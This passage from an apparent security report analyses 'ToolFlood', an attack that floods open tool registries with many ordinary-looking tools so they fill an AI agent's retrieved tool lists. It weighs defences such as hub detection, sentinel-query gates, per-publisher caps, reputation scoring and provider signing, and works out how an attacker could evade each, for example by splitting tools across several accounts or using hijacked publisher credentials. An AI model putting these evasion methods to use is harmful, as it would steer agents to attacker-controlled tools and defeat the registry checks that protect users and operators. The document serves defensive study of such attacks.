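The scanner also ran on a million web passages with no planted hubs. An alert budget of 0.1% would have sent 1,000 of them to a person for review. All 1,000 scored below 10, while hubs planted in the other collections scored 13 to 17. A cut-off of 10 would therefore have produced no false alarms in this sample, although the hubs and the clean passages came from different collections.

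### How often one of ToolFlood's tools appears

According to Habler and colleagues, adversarial hubs appear in the results for 20% to 50% of queries or more, compared with 2% to 5% for normal documents. A ToolFlood attacker doesn't need any single tool to appear that often.

If B tools fill all k places for every request in a task, each tool appears for k/B of those requests on average. The table applies this to air-quality questions with k = 5. For the last column, one request in ten concerns air quality, as in the ToolBench tests.

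| Tools sharing the five places | Average share of air-quality requests | Average share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 145 attacker's tools | 3.4% | 0.34% |
| 30 attacker's tools | 17% | 1.7% |
| 8 benign tools, no attack | 63% | 6.3% |

These figures are inferred, since no published study appears to have run a hub detector on ToolFlood's tools. The rows also assume that the tools fill every place in the results for air-quality questions and never appear for other requests.

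With 145 tools, the average frequency would be far below 20% even in a scan limited to air-quality queries. With 30 tools, the average is close to 20%, and some tools would probably exceed 20% because they cover more questions than others. ToolFlood's published results don't show how unevenly retrievals are distributed among the tools. An attacker could reduce the frequency of the most often retrieved tools by adding others that cover the same questions.

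The eight benign tools would look more like hubs than the attacker's tools would. This comparison is exaggerated, since the eight would not fill every list in practice, but the problem is general. A few good tools for a common task will each appear often, while an attacker can spread appearances across a large set of tools so that each one appears less often.

A detector that judges frequency relative to the rest of the catalogue might do better. The average frequency in a catalogue of N tools is k/N, or 0.04% for ToolBench's 11,759 tools. The 2% to 5% range for normal documents therefore can't describe the average tool in a large catalogue. A ToolFlood tool at 0.34% would appear about eight times as often as the average, which could give it a high outlier score.

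A reviewer might not get through all of the attacker's tools. After an attack with 145 tools, the catalogue has 11,904 tools, and an alert budget of 0.2% covers 24 of them. Even if all 24 belonged to the attacker, 121 malicious tools would remain. An attack with 100 tools still dominated 89.4% of lists, so removing 24 might not help much, although those 24 would probably be the most effective ones. Repeated scans could remove more.

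The other scores are of little help. The attacker's tools all concern one subject, so their spread should be low. Their stability may also be low, because a small change in a query could replace one of the attacker's tools with another. The attacker's tools would still dominate the list, but each tool's own score would look less like a hub's.

### Checking tools before they enter the catalogue

If tools are scanned only after publication, a malicious tool can stay active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead test each document before adding it to the index. They use a fixed set of test queries, called sentinel queries, to represent the expected traffic, and measure the share that would return the new document in their top ten results. If the share exceeds a threshold, they quarantine the document.

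In an index of 100,000 documents with 5,571 sentinel queries, the threshold was about 0.07% of the queries, or roughly four. The gate caught all the planted hubs at the main test setting. It also flagged 86% of natural hubs (the 1% of documents retrieved most often), compared with about 1% of random documents and 1.1% of general overviews.

Such a low threshold might catch some of ToolFlood's tools. It was about seven times the average frequency in that index, and seven times the ToolBench average would be about 0.3%, just below the 0.34% in the table. The result would depend heavily on the sentinel queries. If only one in a hundred of those queries concerned air quality, the attacker's tools would average 0.034%, below the catalogue's average.

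A gate strict enough to stop the attacker's tools would probably also quarantine the most useful benign air-quality tools, unless the operator had another reason to trust them. The gate experiments used documents, so the exact quarantine rate for tools is unknown.

### What group-level detection would need

The closest direct test of the k/B problem, in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, also uses documents. Pathak and Sharma tested their own gate against an attacker who knew the embedding model, the sentinel queries and the threshold, and who placed ten documents around one target query. Each document appeared for too few sentinel queries to exceed the threshold, but together they took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. When the attacker wrote them as ordinary text, all ten passed the gate and filled the top ten.

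This shows that individually inconspicuous items can dominate a list. ToolFlood is somewhat different because it spreads its tools over a whole category of requests without access to the real retriever.

Pathak and Sharma then tried checks on groups of new documents. The first caught every batch of very similar documents, but the attacker avoided it by spreading the documents farther apart while keeping them close to the query. Adding a second check, for documents that the same sentinel queries retrieve, reduced the attacker's share to an average of 4.5 places out of ten, but GPT-4o's choices under MMR suggest that an attacker can still succeed by filling only part of the list.

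There is a limit to what any check of this kind can do. For a detector that uses only the new documents and the sentinel queries,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between attack batches and legitimate ones, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two kinds of batch assign to any event. If the two kinds look the same, TV is near zero and the detector can do little better than flag batches at random.

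A trained classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when the legitimate batches included real documents whose vectors Pathak and Sharma had moved to the kind of location an attacker would use. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from legitimate batches left in their natural locations. How well it would work in practice depends on how often honest publishers add groups of items in the kind of location an attacker would use.

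A second detector also used the queries people made after the documents entered the index. It flagged recent groups of documents that very few different queries retrieved. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads on new topics, it caught all the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

This detector would probably do worse against ToolFlood, because many people ask about air quality or recipes, so the attacker's tools would appear for many genuine queries, just as useful new tools would. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the signal is weaker when an attacker targets popular queries, adds items slowly or submits fake queries.

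For a category-wide attack, an operator could instead measure the share of places that a suspected group G holds:

(1/|Q|) Σ |R(q) ∩ G| / k

Here R(q) is the retrieved list for query q, and the sum runs over the queries in Q. If a group of 145 tools fills every retrieved list, each tool averages 3.4%, but the group's share is 100%. Adding more tools to the group lowers the per-tool average but not the group's share.

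Deciding which tools belong to the group is difficult. ToolFlood's descriptions are too varied for a similarity threshold of 0.92 to group them, and legitimate tools may also appear in the same lists because they serve the same purpose. Publication dates would help against a sudden flood, as would publishers' identities if the attacker used few accounts.

An operator could also save the lists of tools retrieved for a fixed set of common requests and compare them with the lists retrieved after new tools arrive. If three new tools replaced the air-quality index, the pollution forecast and the weather report at once, the change would be obvious even if each new tool looked ordinary. None of these studies tests this method on tools. It would raise false alarms when an honest company released a large server, so a person would still have to review the new tools. If an attacker added tools over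 several months, the operator would have to compare the current lists with those saved before the attacker's first tool arrived, not just with last week's.

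## Publisher limits, reputation and verified identity

ToolFlood's descriptions read like those of benign tools, so some defences judge a tool by its publisher instead of its description. How well these defences work depends largely on what a catalogue requires publishers to prove.

### What open catalogues ask of a publisher

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, still in preview, lists MCP servers and where to find them. It requires publishers to prove they control a namespace, the first part of a server's name. Someone with the GitHub account "alice" can log in and publish under io.github.alice. A company can publish under its web domain by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish in the organisation's name. The registry also checks that publishers control the software packages they list, according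 to a copy of its rules hosted by Glama (2026), a directory of MCP servers.

These checks make it hard for a stranger to publish under a known company's domain. They don't stop anyone from publishing under a new name, since a GitHub account is free.

*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not low-quality servers or servers that do the same thing as others. Their examples of spam include one server submitted under several names and marketing copy attached to unrelated software. A ToolFlood attack with plain descriptions and some working code would match neither example.

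According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the current protections against spam are the namespace check, character limits and manual removal. Stricter rate limits and AI-based spam detection are still under consideration. A limit on listings would do little by itself, because the registry lists servers and each server can offer many tools. GitHub's server has 26, so six servers of that size could hold the 145 tools of an average ToolFlood attack.

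Removal usually starts with a complaint. Model Context Protocol's guidance is to report a malicious server to the site that hosts its package and to open an issue on GitHub. After a removal, the registry marks the entry as deleted but normally keeps its metadata available, and each marketplace that copied the entry decides whether to drop it. Agents are supposed to search these marketplaces, not the registry, so the marketplaces' rules matter more than the registry's.

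Jawad and Brunel describe Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store as similarly open. By default, publishers need only a free account or a cheap domain, and they face no identity vetting, quota or review before publication. Operators typically act only after an agent has used a malicious entry. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), mentions community reports of poisoned tool descriptions on Smithery and Glama, but not of floods.

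### Two places per publisher

A publisher cap limits how many tools from one publisher can appear in a retrieved list. Jawad and Brunel tested a cap of two tools per publisher in a list of five, in the same setting as their text-based defences and with all the attacker's tools under one account. The cap reduced TDR from 89.4% to 0% and ASR from 84.8% to 41.4%. None of the other five defences they tested lowered either figure as much.

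The TDR has to be zero because two tools can't fill five places, so the ASR is more informative. If GPT-4o had chosen at random from five-tool lists with two of the attacker's tools, it would have picked one of them 40% of the time. The cap removed most of the attacker's advantage, but GPT-4o still chose the attacker's tools about that often.

An attacker who expected the cap could probably do better than 41.4%, even with one account, by adding persuasive text like ToolHijacker's. ToolHijacker usually succeeded with a single tool, which a cap of two wouldn't exclude.

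An attacker can also get around the cap by opening more accounts. In the Lyon example, with k = 3 and a cap of two, the attacker's tools at distances of 0.40 and 0.42 stay in the list, but the one at 0.44 drops out and the air-quality index returns to the list. If the attacker publishes the third tool from a second account, the index drops out again. To fill k places under a cap of c, an attacker needs at least k/c accounts, rounded up, so filling a list of five under a cap of two takes at least three accounts.

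Three accounts are enough only if the attacker splits the five tools nearest to a question two, two and one among them. Otherwise the retriever skips a tool and may return a benign one instead. The table shows how often the five nearest tools would satisfy the cap if the attacker assigned tools to accounts at random.

| Accounts | Places the attacker can hold | Five nearest tools satisfy the cap |
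|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 37% |
| 5 | 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 5 | 91% |
| 20 | 5 | 98% |

These percentages are slightly pessimistic for the attacker, whose sixth-nearest tool may also be closer than any benign one.

With only three accounts, the attacker could publish a reworded copy of the whole tool set from each. Every account would then contribute its two nearest tools, so the attacker would need only two original tools, instead of five, to be closer to the question than the nearest benign one. But this triples the number of tools, and semantic deduplication might catch the copies.

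Jawad and Brunel conclude that caps work only when a publisher's identity is expensive or difficult to fake. On a registry that accepts free GitHub accounts, creating ten accounts takes some effort but no money. If each new identity required a deposit or a check of company records, the same cap would be a much stronger defence.

A cap can also make retrieval worse for honest publishers with many tools. In Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' simulated company, 91% of the tools are for Microsoft's Azure platform. If the operator treated Microsoft as one publisher, a task that needed four Azure tools would require at least two searches. The operator could exempt Microsoft from the cap, but then an attacker who stole a Microsoft account could fill the whole list.

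### Reputation in the ranking

Instead of limiting places, a retriever can rank trusted publishers' tools higher. Jawad and Brunel tested this with the formula

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × reputation

They gave the attacker's tools a reputation of 0.3 and benign tools a reputation of 1. TDR fell to 56.2% and ASR to 68.8%.

Reputation adds 0.30 to a benign tool's score and 0.09 to an attacker's, a difference of 0.21. Similarity has a weight of 0.7, so the attacker's tool ranks higher only if its similarity exceeds the benign tool's by more than 0.21/0.7 = 0.30.

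In the Lyon example, the attacker's lead is far too small:

| Tool | Similarity | Reputation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City air-quality index | 0.55 | 1 | 0.685 |
| Pollution forecast | 0.52 | 1 | 0.664 |
| Weather report | 0.49 | 1 | 0.643 |
| Attacker's first tool | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.510 |
| Attacker's second tool | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.496 |
| Attacker's third tool | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.482 |

All three benign tools return to the list, and the attacker has none.

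The formula should have nearly the same effect on ToolFlood's real tools. To dominate a list, the attacker's fifth-nearest tool must be more than 0.30 closer to the query than the nearest benign tool. Across the ten ToolBench tasks, the nearest benign tool is 0.47 away on average, so the attacker would typically need five tools within 0.17 of the query. Even for food and recipes, where benign tools are farthest away, the limit would be about 0.24. ToolFlood aims for a distance of 0.30, and in the threshold test it needed 282 tools per task to cover queries at a distance of 0.20, while the attacker in the defence test had only 100.

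A TDR of 56.2% is therefore much higher than the formula predicts, and the published description of the test doesn't explain the gap. The retriever may have applied the formula only to a shortlist of the nearest tools. If the attacker's tools filled that shortlist, reputation could only change their order.

A shortlist of 50, the number used in the MMR test, would not fully explain the result. MMR left the attacker in full control of 40.2% of lists, so at most 40.2% of those shortlists contained no benign tool. A shorter shortlist could account for the remaining domination, which is at least 16 percentage points.

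Alternatively, the retriever may have rescaled the similarities before combining them with reputation. If it stretched a range of 0.45–0.75 to 0–1, for example, a real lead of 0.09 would count as 0.30. Many of the attacker's tools could have a lead that large. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well the formula works on unscaled similarities across the whole catalogue.

ASR was 12.6 points above TDR, so GPT-4o picked an attacker's tool from at least 29% of the lists that still contained a benign one. Reputation changed the ranking, but nothing in the test suggests that GPT-4o used it when choosing a tool.

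### Publishers without a history

The test also assumes that the operator knows which publishers deserve a low reputation, but in practice the operator cannot tell a new attacker from a new honest publisher.

If the operator gives every newcomer a reputation of 0.3, an honest new tool faces the same handicap as an attacker's. A new air-quality tool with a similarity of 0.60 would rank below an established tool with a similarity of 0.31, even though the established tool might have little to do with air quality. The new tool would then get few calls with which to build a reputation.

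A higher starting reputation helps honest newcomers and attackers equally. If newcomers start at r and established publishers have a reputation of 1, a new tool needs a similarity lead of more than

(0.3/0.7) × (1 − r)

With r = 0.6, the required lead is 0.17, which is also the difference between ToolFlood's distance threshold of 0.30 and the average benign distance of 0.47. Many of ToolFlood's tools could therefore outrank benign ones again. With r = 0.9, the required lead is only 0.04.

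Using download counts in ranking, as ClawHub's formula does, has the same problem because it delays anyone who publishes a better skill as well as attackers. An attacker might also use several accounts to call and rate one another's tools, or run useful tools for months before changing them.

### What a verified identity proves

Verifying a publisher's identity makes it easier to hold the publisher responsible. An operator can ban the publisher after an attack, apply a cap to all of its tools and keep a record of its conduct. None of these measures changes how an embedding model represents a description. Jawad and Brunel point out that a verified publisher can place tools next to the target queries just as an anonymous one can.

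A registry may also verify little about a publisher's identity. The MCP Registry can confirm that a publisher controls a domain, but not who the publisher is or whether they describe their tools honestly. Model Context Protocol prohibits publishers from falsely implying that another party endorses their servers, but someone still has to notice violations.

The checks can also contain mistakes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in how the MCP Registry confirmed that a publisher controlled a container image (a packaged program). If the site hosting the image refused the registry's request because of too much traffic, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing. An attacker could cause this deliberately.

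GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists a second flaw. An attacker who controlled one installation of the registry software could reuse a victim's login token on another installation and publish under the victim's GitHub namespace.

Even a correct check can't tell an account's owner from someone who has taken it over. Two attacks on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, illustrate this. Jawad and Brunel describe both, citing an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database:

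- **Shai-Hulud, September 2025:** A worm used stolen credentials from package maintainers to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their legitimate names.
- **TanStack, May 2026:** Attackers took over the automated system that publishes the project's releases and used it to push out 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Because that system was genuine, the releases carried valid proof of origin.

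Neither attack involved tool retrieval, but developers distribute many MCP servers as npm packages, and the MCP Registry relies partly on npm to scan their code. A hijacked package could give an established server new tool descriptions.

An attacker could also use stolen registry credentials. According to Model Context Protocol, a token for an organisation's namespace can publish and overwrite any server in it. Under the reputation formula, tools from a hijacked account could start with a reputation of 1 and need no extra similarity. With a cap of two tools per publisher, the attacker would still need at least three accounts to fill a list of five. A worm that spreads between maintainers might provide them.

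Jawad and Brunel say these incidents show that such hijacking is possible, but not that it is common. They consider vetted catalogues a harder, secondary target, and their measured results apply only to open catalogues.

### Binding a tool to its provider

MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server but not across servers. According to *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), hosts, the programs that run agents, don't verify the tool call that the model returns. If two servers offer tools with the same name, the host may call the wrong one. Shen and colleagues add that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic proof of a server's identity, so trust depends on the server's web address or location on the user's computer.

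Anbiaee and colleagues, whose experiment showed models choosing copied tools from the wrong server, propose binding each tool to a verified provider. The agent's software would treat a tool as its name, description, schema and other metadata together with an identity p(t) that the publisher can't simply write into the text. They suggest several ways to do this, none of which they tested:

- The provider signs the tool's metadata, so that software can detect a forgery or a later change.
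- Each tool has a permanent identifier that includes its provider.
- The software stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the schema and compares it before a call.
- The software blocks a call if the provider isn't the intended one, whatever the model chose.

Verified identity matters most when tool descriptions can easily sway the model. If the user asks for the City of Lyon's own air-quality index, the software can reject an identical tool from another provider, however official its description sounds.

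However, the check can only accept or reject the tools it receives. The legitimate tool was visible in every trial that Anbiaee and colleagues ran. If ToolFlood has filled all five places, the software rejects all five and has nothing to call. That prevents a hostile call, but the user still doesn't get the index.

To recover the legitimate tool, the software would have to use the provider's identity during retrieval. It could rank only tools from the city's verified domain, which would exclude the attacker's 145 tools. This could be a strong defence against top-k domination when the provider is known in advance, for example because the user named it or an employer requires it.

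Many requests don't name a provider. For example, someone who asks whether the air is clean enough for a run probably doesn't mind which service answers. For such requests, every tool with a valid signature passes the check, including the attacker's. The attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because ToolFlood works with new tools under their own names.

### Allow-lists and reserved places

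An allow-list admits only tools or publishers that the operator has approved. An attacker then has to pass the review or compromise someone who has already passed it. When the Model Context Protocol project launched its registry, it expected companies with strict security requirements to run private registries, using the project's registry data as a starting point (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The hosted tool searches from Anthropic and OpenAI work somewhat like allow-lists because they cover only tools that the developer has declared.

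If the operator's approved list names publishers, any new tool from a hijacked account enters the catalogue immediately. Listing particular versions and storing their hashes would hold malicious updates, like those in the npm attacks, for review. The operator would also have to review every legitimate update, which is a lot of work for a catalogue of thousands of tools.

Approval rules often favour established projects. Stacklok, which maintains a registry for its ToolHive software, combines automated checks with manual review and separates "Verified" servers from experimental or community ones. Its criteria include minimum numbers of GitHub stars and maintainers. A new one-person project could fail these criteria even if its tool is good. Stars also measure popularity more than safety.

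Reserved places are a compromise between an allow-list and an open catalogue. The retriever sets aside m of the k places for the nearest tools from trusted publishers and fills the rest as usual. An attacker without a trusted account can then hold at most k − m places, however many accounts they open, which is the main advantage over a publisher cap.

If three of five places were reserved for trusted tools, the attacker would hold at most two, as in the cap experiment. ASR might again be around 41% if the trusted tools were as suitable as the benign tools in that test, though persuasive descriptions could raise it. In Yeon and colleagues' control, many trials still failed even though the list always contained a satisfactory tool.

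Reserved places work only if trusted publishers offer a suitable tool. Suppose the operator in the Lyon example reserves one of three places and trusts only the official monitoring stations. Their readings take the reserved place with a similarity of 0.45, although they ranked fourth even before the attack. If no trusted publisher offers air-quality data, the reserved place goes to an irrelevant tool, and the attacker's two tools are the only ones on the list that fit the question.
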